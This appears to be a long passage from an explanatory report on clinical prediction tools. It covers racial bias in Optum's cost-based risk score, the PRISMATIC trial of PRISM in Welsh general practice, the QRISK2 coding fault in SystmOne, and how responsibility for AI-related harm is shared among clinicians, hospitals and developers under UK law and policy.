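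However, when places are limited, giving one to a healthier patient can mean that a sicker patient goes without. Suppose a man with heart failure misses out on the programme and ends up in an emergency department. A nurse phoning him every week might have learned that he was gaining weight, a sign of fluid building up, and arranged treatment. Nobody files an incident report, because nobody made a mistake in the care he did receive. The study did not measure how often harm like this occurred, so the number of patients harmed is much less well established than the size of the gap in illness.

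Some current frameworks would make a low rating harder to justify. Under FAIR-AI, reviewers would probably give the tool a longer review because of the framework's question about existing disparities. But they could still approve it if they looked only at how accurately it predicts cost. The Society of Actuaries measured accuracy by cost prediction when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

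Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, proposes a better question: is the algorithm predicting what it is supposed to predict, accurately and equitably? A hospital can answer it in two steps:

1. Ask the developer exactly which variable the model predicts. "Total medical spending next year" is a much more revealing answer than "health risk".
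2. Take patients with similar scores and compare their actual health, group by group.

Neither step requires access to the software's code, so the developer cannot refuse on the grounds of trade secrets. But the hospital needs reliable data on health and on the groups it wants to compare. Besides racial groups, these could include poorer, rural and less-educated patients who face barriers to care, for whom Obermeyer expects the same problem.

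### Optum's response

Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading", as Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It said the cost model was only one of many elements meant to be used in selecting patients, and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. This is the usual argument for giving an advisory tool a low risk rating. It is a weak reply to this study because the enrolment figures already included the effect of doctors' knowledge, and most of the bias remained.

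In Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, a company spokesperson later attributed the finding to "one health system's incorrect use" and said the tool was not intended to help doctors make care decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, which described the cost model as one of the things health systems should use to choose patients for clinical programmes. Obermeyer agreed that the software was unbiased as a predictor of cost, but replied that everyone knew it predicted cost and was still using it to predict risk.

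The manufacturer's own analysis also shows that the gap between cost and illness was not limited to one hospital's patients. Before the study came out, the manufacturer repeated the researchers' work on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. After accounting for risk scores, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The analysis does not establish how other hospitals used the score.

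New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). They told the company to either show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In his 2024 testimony, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictions as "health risks" or "health needs".

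### Choosing a better target

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found a similar bias in a nationally representative US survey. Models they trained to predict high spending inherited the bias, but simple statistical corrections reduced it considerably. Their work supports the original finding more strongly than later reanalyses of the dataset released by Obermeyer's team do, because it used different data.

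Those reanalyses are more useful as advice on building a better score. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares two models that both predict cost. One used all the available information, and the other used only current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The simpler model was fairer and more accurate at identifying patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. A hospital that can only train a model to predict cost may therefore do better with fewer inputs.

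*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) identifies a further problem with using cost to measure illness. The error rates differed between patients in the programme and those outside it, perhaps because enrolled patients receive more care and so cost more. If a developer retrains a score on such data, the new version could count the effects of past enrolment as a sign of need.

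The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too. A count gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as severe heart failure, and extra nursing would not always help the sickest patients most. Hospitals may need to compare several targets before choosing one, but this need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a method for comparing total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions on a sample of 1,024 patients.

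### Proxy targets in governance checklists

Governance proposals increasingly treat the choice of target as something to review. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, from an expert panel, divides an algorithm's life into five phases, starting with problem formulation, which comes before data selection. *Introducing the Team Card*, a 2025 governance tool, uses the Optum case to argue that bias can enter when a team chooses between reducing costs and improving access to care. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a framework that assigns responsibilities throughout a tool's life, and cites the case as one example of unclear accountability.

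Victoria's guidance mentions proxy variables, but people also use that term for inputs, such as a postcode that stands in for race. An applicant could therefore check every input to the Optum score and never question its target. A clearer checklist would ask what the hospital wants to know, what the model predicts, and how the two differ between groups of patients. For the Optum score, the hospital wanted to know who needed extra care, and the model predicted who would cost the most. Answering the third question would have required someone to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

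## Two risk tools in British general practice

The Optum score went wrong because it predicted cost when the hospital wanted to know about illness. PRISM, a risk tool for general practices in Wales, predicted what its users wanted to know about as well as similar tools did. But in a large trial it did not reduce emergency admissions and may have increased them. QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator, was also sound, but a fault in the surrounding software gave some patients wrong scores for about seven years. PRISM and QRISK2 are both statistical models older than today's AI, and both left every decision to the GP.

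### PRISM and the payments that came with it

PRISM estimated each patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. It used 37 variables from hospital records, GP records and a measure of local deprivation. NHS staff updated the scores monthly and sorted each practice's patients into four groups, from the 80% at lowest risk to the 0.5% at highest risk. PRISM was meant to help GPs find patients who were likely to be admitted and treat them early enough to keep them at home.

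Practices got a two-hour training session, a handbook and support from two local GPs, but nobody specified when to look at the scores or what to do next. The Welsh government did pay them to review high-risk patients. To earn the money, a practice had to list the 5% of its patients at greatest risk, review a tenth of those, write a plan for each and hold at least four meetings a year about their care.

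### The PRISMATIC trial

Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, tested PRISM in 32 practices in south Wales with 230,099 patients. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which the practices got the tool a few at a time, as Kaiser Permanente's hospitals had, but in an entirely random order. The researchers could then compare practices that had the tool with those still waiting, and each practice with itself before it got the tool.

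The table shows yearly averages per patient. The last two columns give the change after adjustment for differences such as age and deprivation.

| Outcome | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Change, ordinary scale | Change, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.16 | 0.17 | Not significant | +1% |
| Emergency department visits | 0.36 | 0.36 | Not significant | +3% |
| Days in hospital | 0.79 | 0.73 | No effect | +3% |
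| Outpatient visits | 1.70 | 1.72 | Not significant | +5% |
| Days with GP activity | 14.10 | 14.08 | +0.14 | +1% |
| NHS cost | £1,535 | £1,548 | +£76 | Also higher |

The two scales matter because most patients had no emergency admission and a few had many, so a few very ill people can strongly affect an ordinary average. Taking logarithms reduces their influence. Snooks and colleagues based their main conclusion, that PRISM increased admissions and other NHS use, on the log scale. On the ordinary scale, the estimate is 5 more emergency admissions per 1,000 patients a year, with a plausible range from 7 fewer to 16 more (full trial report, Snooks 2018).

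The log scale has a weakness too, because it can make admissions look more frequent when patients are followed for longer. Patients spent longer, on average, in the phase with PRISM than in the phase without it, and the researchers converted admissions in both phases to yearly rates. If 1,000 patients have 100 admissions a year between them, each for a different person, then 50 people have one admission in six months, a yearly rate of 2 each. In twelve months, 100 people have one, a yearly rate of 1 each. The average of ln(1 + rate) across all 1,000 patients is 0.055 for the six months and 0.069 for the twelve, although admissions were equally frequent. The difference in length could therefore account for part of the reported rise.

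It may not explain all of it. After adjusting for the time patients spent in each phase, the trial also found that more patients had at least one emergency admission with PRISM. NIHR's *Introducing a primary care risk prediction tool did not reduce emergency admissions* gives the shares as 7.1% with PRISM and 4.7% without, but these figures exaggerate the gap because they aren't adjusted for that time.

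The size of the £76 increase in cost per patient depends heavily on the statistical model, because the difference before adjustment was only £14. The software itself cost about 11p per patient in the first year.

Patients returned 2,362 questionnaires, a response rate of 45%, and the results were mixed. Satisfaction was slightly lower with PRISM, at 4.20 compared with 4.27. Mental health scores did not clearly differ, and a combined measure of quality of life was unchanged. Physical health scores improved by about 1.5 points, but the highest-risk patients had better average physical scores than the lowest-risk patients, which is so unlikely that the improvement is hard to trust. Death rates did not clearly differ.

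The firmest conclusion is that PRISM did not produce the reduction in emergency admissions that the NHS wanted. Even the most favourable end of the plausible range is a fall of about 5%.

### How an accurate score can lead to worse care

PRISM ranked patients reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.749, but it underestimated the risk for those most likely to go into hospital. A GP can respond to a correct score in an unhelpful way, so the tool's accuracy does not show whether it helped.

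A 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease might have a score of 60. The score is accurate if about 60 in every 100 patients with that score have an emergency admission within a year. It does not show what would keep him at home or whether hospital would help him. His GP visits because of the score and finds him a little breathless. Without the score, she might have adjusted his inhalers and waited. Because of it, and because no nurse is free to check on him over the weekend, she sends him to hospital, where he may catch an infection or lose the strength to manage at home.

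The GP had no wrong output to catch, so even a catch rate of 100% would not have protected this man. His admission also makes the prediction come true, so anyone who checked PRISM only against later admissions would count the prediction as a success.

For *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* (2021), Evans, Dale and colleagues interviewed 22 GPs and practice managers about how they had used the scores. One GP described bringing patients in to write care plans and then admitting some to hospital because they looked unwell. This fits the explanation Snooks and colleagues favour, that PRISM and the payments made GPs aware of unmet needs and lowered their threshold for sending people to hospital.

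An extra admission is good care if the GP has found a neglected chest infection that needs hospital treatment, but harmful if the patient would have recovered at home. The trial did not establish how ill the extra patients were. If PRISM had mainly uncovered neglected illness, deaths might have fallen, but the follow-up of at most 16 months may have been too short to show it.

A shortage of alternatives to hospital probably contributed. A GP in the trial phoned a community team about a nursing home resident who had stopped drinking. The team had no free appointments for two days, so the resident had to go to hospital. The health board had planned to give practices more access to such teams, but this did not happen during the trial.

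Evans and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Patients who received extra attention may have become more worried about their health and sought emergency care themselves. This seems the weaker of the two, because GPs generally did not tell patients their scores, partly to avoid alarming them. Alternatively, GPs who spent time on the reviews may have had less time for other patients.

All of these explanations must be consistent with how little the practices used PRISM. Staff logged in only 260 times, about eight times per practice, although many printed the lists. Most practices used PRISM for under 0.5% of their patients. An extra 5 admissions per 1,000 patients would come to about 1,150 a year across the trial. The highest-risk group contained 1,129 people, so each would have needed about one extra admission a year to account for the whole rise, but their average number of admissions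 fell from 3.48 to 3.30.

The reviews alone therefore can't easily explain an increase of that size. The log-scale rise also appeared among the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom few practices reviewed. GPs may have become more cautious with all their patients, or had less time for those they didn't review, or much of the rise may have been unrelated to PRISM. Evans and colleagues point out that a trial this large can detect small changes in behaviour that staff barely notice. This could reasonably explain a very small increase in admissions, but it explains an extra £76 per patient less convincingly.

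The trial also could not separate the effect of the software from that of the payment. Practices did not have to review high-risk patients until they had PRISM, and most used it mainly to earn the payment. By the final interviews, only two practices were still using it after submitting their reports. Several GPs thought the scheme targeted the wrong patients, because practices already knew their highest-risk patients well and could do more for those at medium risk.

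### Rating the effect of a correct score

A hazard log that lists only wrong outputs leaves out what may have happened in Wales. An assessor can add an entry such as "accurate high score leads to an unnecessary admission", but can't judge how likely that is from the tool's accuracy or from how often clinicians catch its errors. To judge that, the assessor needs to compare what happens to patients with and without the tool.

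Such a comparison need not be expensive. A health authority can rarely install software in every practice on the same day, so it can choose the order at random and use the practices still waiting as a comparison group. It should also decide beforehand what staff will do for a patient with a high score. Kaiser Permanente's nurses had a set procedure and a rapid-response colleague to call, whereas GPs with PRISM had a list of patients and often nobody to refer them to.

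### The fault in QRISK2

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs use the result when deciding whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In 2014, national guidance lowered the risk threshold for offering statins from 20% to 10%.

Many GPs used a version of QRISK2 built into SystmOne, a patient-records system from the company TPP. SystmOne could fill in the calculator from the patient's record, but in 2016 TPP found that this step did not work properly. According to NHS England's letter to practices, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, scores could be wrong if the calculator had taken its entries from the record, or if a practice had used the scores to search for high-risk patients. The fault did not affect GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves, or those who used the public QRISK2 website.

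TPP traced the errors to the codes that records systems use for diagnoses and other facts, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). QRISK2 used one set of codes and SystmOne used another, so the software needed a list that matched them. Some codes were missing from the list and others were matched wrongly. If the code for a patient's kidney disease were missing, for example, the calculator would treat her as not having the disease and her score would be too low.

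The affected scores went back to 2009. TPP reported the fault to the NHS's information centre, and the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, heard about it on 26 April 2016, according to Management in Practice. The MHRA wrote to practices on 11 May and then directed TPP to disable the calculator. On 9 June, it announced that the problem was fixed (MHRA, 2016). It confirmed that the fault had made some scores too high and others too low, and said the overall risk to the affected patients was low.

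These accounts credit TPP with the discovery but don't explain what prompted the company to look. The date of the discovery is also uncertain. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before the calculator went offline (*Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). If so, someone at TPP probably suspected a problem well before April, while GPs could still use the tool.

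### Reviewing a quarter of a million patients

TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients needed a review, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Most needed only a check of their records, because the difference between the old and new scores was usually small. The main danger was to patients whose scores had crossed a treatment threshold. NHS England prioritised people not taking statins whose scores had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

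The new scores could not show the fault's exact effect. They used current information, so a man's score might have gone from 9% to 12% partly because he was several years older. If a woman had taken statins for years and now scored below 10%, nobody could say what she would have scored without them. NHS England suggested that GPs explain this uncertainty and let such patients choose whether to continue taking statins.

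The review was also slow. Practices received their lists in May 2016, but months later about half had not opened them, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) then offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP. It gave them until 31 October 2017, 18 months after the fault came to light, to start any treatment that patients needed.

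### Why thousands of GPs were not thousands of checks

TPP told Pulse that SystmOne presented QRISK2 as an advisory tool. Each score went to a clinician for review, and many different clinicians must have reviewed scores over seven years. An assessor might expect at least one of them to find the fault.

Some arithmetic shows how strong that expectation would be if the checks were independent. The chance that nobody reports a fault is:

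(1 − chance that one wrong score leads to a report) ^ number of wrong scores

If each of the 260,000 wrong scores had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reported, the NHS could expect 26 reports, and the chance of receiving none would be about 5 in a trillion. Some GPs may have reported odd scores, but the fault still lasted about seven years.

The checks were not independent because the GPs all saw scores from the same faulty list of codes. Suppose a woman's true risk was 12% and the calculator showed 9%. Her GP would have no reason to doubt such an ordinary score. If a colleague reopened the calculator a year later, it would fill itself in from the same record, and the similar result would seem to confirm the first. The GPs also could not learn from what happened next, since someone with a 9% risk can have a heart attack without the score being wrong.

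A GP who corrected a missing diagnosis by hand would have fixed that patient's score but left the fault in place for other patients. A practice had little reason to suspect a wider problem, because the fault affected only about 100 of its thousands of patients.

A separate check would have calculated the score in a different way. A tester could create imaginary patients, one for each relevant diagnosis code, and run them through both SystmOne and the QRISK2 website. Any difference between the two scores would point to a faulty code. This test needs no clinical judgement, and a supplier can repeat it after every change to the calculator, the codes or the records system. Once a tool is in use, analysts can also compare the number of patients who have a diagnosis in their records with the number the tool counts as having it.

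The English scoring table also gives a higher severity to a fault that harms several patients. The regulator's description of the risk as low may be fair for any one patient, but if the fault had led to an avoidable heart attack or stroke in one in 1,000 of the 260,000 patients, 260 people would have been affected. The official notices do not report how many people came to harm.

A single practice would be unlikely to see this, because at the same invented rate only one practice in ten would have a patient who came to harm. Each practice could honestly rate the hazard as minor, so the supplier or a national body has to rate it across all the practices that use the software.

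### What the NHS has done since

Wales stopped its planned introduction of PRISM because of the trial. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, estimate that this saves £220 million a year. They assume that PRISM would have added £72 to the cost of care for every patient in the country, so their estimate is at least as uncertain as the trial's cost estimate.

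By contrast, the rest of the UK adopted risk tools widely. Between 2014 and 2017, NHS England committed £480 million to a scheme in which practices identified and supported people at high risk of hospital admission. Over 95% of practices took part, and most used risk tools, but a planned national evaluation never took place. According to Snooks, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, more than two-thirds of practices in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland now have access to at least one such tool.

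Newer tools have followed. In December 2023, NHS England announced that an AI tool would help services in the south-west find people at risk of emergency admission. Liley, Bohner and colleagues describe one for Scotland in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. The NHS still publishes practical advice on the approach, such as the Health Economics Unit's *Risk stratification* (2024).

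PRISM's result may not apply to all of these. Kingston and colleagues cite a US study in which admissions gradually fell, especially for conditions that good primary care can control. However, most studies used a risk tool to choose patients for both the treatment and comparison groups, so they cannot show the tool's own effect.

The PRISMATIC team designed a second study to fill this gap. It compares about 205 areas of England that approved risk tools at different times, using hospital data from 2010 to 2021. It also examines whether GPs began admitting patients who were less seriously ill once they had a tool, which could help distinguish a lower threshold for admission from the discovery of unmet need. The study was due to end in July 2025, but in June 2026 the project's web page, PRIME Centre Wales' *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, still listed its results as "to follow".

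QRISK3, a more accurate version of QRISK2, appeared in 2018, but GP records systems still did not include it in September 2025, according to Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*. The British Medical Association attributed the delay to apparent concerns about funding and liability. GPs who wanted a QRISK3 score had to type 22 pieces of information into a website. In 2023/24, GPs used QRISK2 for 92% of scores.

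A tired GP can type in the wrong blood pressure, but that mistake affects one patient and may not be repeated. A built-in calculator prevents such mistakes and saves time, but any fault in its code list affects every practice that uses it. That risk is a good reason to test the list thoroughly when suppliers add QRISK3, but it doesn't justify leaving GPs to type in the values.

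## Who answers for harm when the clinician decides

Suppose the faulty QRISK2 calculator had shown a woman's risk as 9% instead of 12%, her GP had decided against a statin, and she had then had a heart attack. The supplier could say that its software only supports clinical judgement. The health service could say that its hazard log lists the GP's review as a control. The woman's notes would record that the GP made the decision. All of this could be true even though the GP had no practical way of knowing that the score was wrong.

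A low risk rating adds to this problem, because more depends on the clinician when a hospital has fewer other safeguards. Manufacturers in England already pass some controls to hospitals. A hospital can then write "clinician reviews output" in the log and pass those controls on to ward staff, who have nobody to pass them to.

### The liability-sink argument

Jia, Sharma, Habli and colleagues named this problem in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the usual way of using AI in healthcare reduces clinicians to a "sense check" on the tool while leaving them legally accountable for the decision. The term is an analogy with a heat sink, a part that draws heat away from a component. A clinician who becomes a liability sink draws blame away from the people who designed, chose and set up the tool, even if those people's decisions contributed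 to the harm.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) argue in their white paper *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation answers for having followed it. Clinicians also have to explain why they rejected a recommendation if the patient then comes to harm, and a barrister would be sure to ask them. In both cases the clinician had no control over how the tool reached its output. The developer could correct a fault for every patient at once, but is under little legal pressure to do so.

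The argument is less convincing about money than about blame. An NHS trust is legally responsible for its employees' negligence, so it would normally pay the compensation if a hospital doctor was at fault. But the doctor could still face a complaint or an investigation by the General Medical Council (GMC), which can strike doctors off the register. One clinician told the researchers that he or she would not put a GMC registration "on the line" for a model's statistics.

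### How Shared CAIRE compared recommendations with information

The white paper draws on Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a project on how different kinds of AI support affect clinicians. The MPS Foundation, which is linked to the Medical Protection Society, funded the project. The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in who is held responsible for harm.

The researchers wrote six scenarios, three about whether to move a patient with diabetes to insulin and three about whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean. The participants were NHS clinicians experienced enough to make these decisions independently, and they held mock consultations with actors. Each clinician worked through the three scenarios in their own specialty, with three randomly selected kinds of support from the six below. The AI tool was an imitation, so the researchers controlled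 what it displayed.

| Model | What the clinician received |
|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | No AI |
| 2. Prevalent | A recommendation with little to back it up |
| 3. No recommendation | Relevant information, such as the risk that the womb would rupture |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Both |
| 5 and 6. Conversational | The results of an AI conversation with the patient, in one version designed for efficiency and one designed for quality |

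The researchers interviewed the clinicians straight afterwards and surveyed the actors. They also asked a separate group of clinicians to read the transcripts and judge whether the decisions were appropriate, which roughly imitates how an English court tests for negligence. The study was small. Labels on the published quotations go up to 8 for obstetrics and 13 for diabetes, which suggests about 21 participants and 63 consultations, or about ten per model.

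Participants generally preferred the third model. Several liked having the figures to hand, and one pointed out that a clinician could show them to the patient. Many were uneasy about recommendations. One obstetric participant said the tool had not accounted for a woman's trauma from her last delivery, and another said a bare recommendation made a grey area look clear-cut.

Clinicians found it particularly unpleasant to disagree with the tool. One diabetes clinician felt under pressure to start insulin, but would have been more comfortable continuing with changes to the patient's lifestyle. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, cited by Lawton and colleagues, 54% felt they would be confident ignoring advice they disagreed with. The simulations suggest that this is harder during a consultation than those doctors expected.

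Lawton and colleagues recommend that AI tools give clinicians information but not recommendations until the UK revises its product liability law. Their evidence better supports the claim that this would make clinicians comfortable than that it would make patients safe, because preferring statistics does not show that clinicians notice wrong ones. The white paper also counts risk scores as information, so its proposal would allow a calculator that shows 9% instead of 12%, and the GP would be no better able to spot the error. Clinicians were not always comfortable without a recommendation, either. One participant using the third model felt guilty and exposed when disagreeing with its output.

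### Negligence and the hospital's own duty

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs, clarifies how English law applies to new technology, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers only harm that nobody intended. It is guidance and does not bind the courts, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

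The drafters expect existing law to cover most cases. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies their analysis to clinical negligence. Courts would probably continue to use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. Under this test, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have supported the decision and their opinion stands up to logical analysis.

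A clinician who does not understand a tool well enough, or does not properly oversee its output, is more likely to be negligent. The drafters conclude that a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is good at finding tumours could also be negligent.

An NHS trust also owes its patients its own non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible even if it hands part of the work to someone else. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the drafters' example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, but it can try to recover the money afterwards through its contract or under legislation on sharing liability. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the drafters expanded their analysis of these duties after consulting on a draft.

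The table applies these principles to an invented case. An AI tool gives a low risk score to a man with pneumonia, a doctor sends him home, and he dies. A court could decide differently on the details.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor relied on the score although the man was blue-lipped and struggling to breathe | The doctor | The doctor was probably negligent, and the trust answers for its employee |
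| Blood results had stopped reaching the tool, and the trust had no alarm for missing data | The trust | The trust probably failed in its own duty |
| The model was wrong about patients like him, although the trust had tested it and the doctor had examined him carefully | Perhaps the developer, perhaps nobody | The doctor was probably not negligent, and the family may have to prove that someone else was |

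In the third case, the family could receive no compensation. Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on a wrong output did not breach any duty. The trust's non-delegable duty helps the family only if somebody was careless, because it is a duty to ensure reasonable care, not a good result.

Under the product liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless, but the Act fits software poorly. It might cover AI built into a scanner but not the same model sold as a separate program. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product and planned to consult on changes in late 2026. The EU has already revised its rules, but the revision does not apply in the UK.

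Clinicians are therefore less exposed in law than the liability-sink argument implies, because they are not automatically at fault for failing to catch errors they could not have found. But to show that relying on the tool was reasonable, a doctor needs evidence about it, and most of that evidence belongs to the trust and the developer. Clyde & Co advises defendants to preserve records of training, validation, warnings and oversight. If the trust kept no record of what the tool displayed, the doctor may have only their own memory of it.

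### Proposals to share responsibility

In the United States, the American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed that physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools should each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against harm to patients from clinical AI when they do not control much of the tools' development and deployment. This position is unsurprising because the AMA represents physicians. Its issue brief does not change the law.

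The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reached a similar view after hearing from more than 12,000 people, including patients and technology companies. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the public supports AI in healthcare on certain conditions, including meaningful human oversight. According to Patient Safety Learning's (2026) summary of the commission's evidence, patients expected a clinician to check clinical decisions involving AI, but respondents disagreed about whether the clinician, the healthcare provider or the manufacturer should be liable if an AI system contributed to harm.

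*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that a system has already shaped or settled. Requiring a clinician to approve every output would not prevent this.

In its September 2026 report, the commission recommended a "shared-responsibility model", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out the risk controls and each side's commitments, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. It also wants patients to have access to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard.

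This could make it harder to write a vague control into the contract. If a manufacturer proposes "clinician reviews output", the hospital can ask what the clinician will see on the screen and who will pay for the training.

HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, agreed in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that no single organisation can manage the safety of AI and that lines of accountability must be clear. She particularly welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, to use when designing and testing products. Manufacturers could then find out, before any hospital buys a tool, whether clinicians notice its errors.

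Medical Protection welcomed the commission's view that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. The government accepted the recommendations in October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Hospitals may therefore get clearer responsibilities while the law on defective software stays the same.

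### The case for keeping clinicians accountable

A developer never meets the patient, and a hospital committee approves a tool for thousands of people at once. The clinician is the one who can notice that a patient has recently become confused or does not want the treatment. People are more likely to look for such things when they know they will have to justify a decision. If clinicians could pass the blame to the software, some might check less carefully.

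JMW, a law firm that acts for claimants, argues in *AI in the NHS* that the Medical Protection Society's fears are misplaced, because clinicians must use their own judgement to verify a tool's advice and the law has adapted to new surgical and diagnostic methods before. Attendees at a Harvard Medical School event also recommended that clinicians remain legally responsible, but wanted AI companies to accept part of the liability if health systems adopt the tools widely. Lawton and colleagues want clinicians to share the responsibility with others.

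Clinicians also act on imperfect tests every day. As one Shared CAIRE participant put it, "you can't blame a tool for the decision you make". For example, a doctor who uses a blood test to help rule out a clot in the lung knows that it sometimes misses one, and can order a scan if the patient looks ill. If she sends a badly breathless man home based on the test alone, it is fair to ask her to explain that decision.

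But suppose the laboratory puts another patient's result in the man's record, and nothing about it looks odd. Few people would blame the doctor for believing it, and the laboratory would have to explain the mistake. The comparison with tests is a good argument for holding clinicians responsible for how they use a result, but not for a hidden fault in it.

### What clinicians need from the hospital

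To treat a score like a blood test, clinicians need to know how often it is wrong and for which patients. Lawton and colleagues want companies to explain a tool's purpose, the settings in which they validated it, the limits of its training data and its decision thresholds. They want hospitals to give staff protected time to learn this. A hospital can add its own findings, for example that the tool often misses deterioration in patients under 40. But training would not have enabled a GP to see a missing diagnosis code inside QRISK2, so the hazard log should name someone else to look for faults of that kind.

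Checking also takes time, which a hospital can estimate. If a doctor receives 30 scores in a shift and needs four minutes to compare each with the patient's record, checking them all takes two hours. If he has only half an hour, he can check seven and must take the other 23 on trust. A hospital that lists his review as a control for all 30 is holding him responsible for checks it hasn't given him time to make.

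Clinicians also need the authority to override the tool. A junior doctor who disagrees with a score during a night shift must be able to act on her own judgement or reach a senior colleague. Lawton and colleagues ask for guidance that says clinicians do not have to defer to an AI output and that nobody should treat a tool as a senior colleague. A manager can easily undermine such guidance by treating frequent disagreement with the tool as poor performance.

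Overriding an AI tool can feel risky even to clinicians who have the authority to do it. Lawton and colleagues cite research in which jurors thought it more reasonable for a clinician to accept an AI recommendation, even a non-standard one, than to reject it. Juries do not normally decide negligence claims in England, but colleagues and managers may judge clinicians the same way.

Some invented numbers show the possible effect. Suppose a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation has a 20% chance of getting the blame, while a doctor who overrides a correct one has a 60% chance. A doctor who cared only about avoiding blame would override the tool when:

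chance that the tool is wrong × 20% > chance that the tool is right × 60%

Rejecting the tool's advice is safer for the doctor only if the doctor is more than 75% sure that the advice is wrong. A doctor who is 70% sure is safer following it, even though it will probably harm the patient. Few doctors reason so coldly, but even a slight tendency to do so would lower the catch rate that the hospital is relying on.

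A hospital can reduce the imbalance by judging both kinds of mistake on whether the decision was reasonable given what the clinician knew at the time. It can also store what the tool displayed, so that the clinician does not have to rely on memory. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, published guidance on AI and indemnity alongside the commission's report. A trust could use this guidance to tell staff before launch which claims its indemnity covers. It can also promise to give the clinician its records of how the tool was performing, though it cannot promise how the GMC or a court will see a case.
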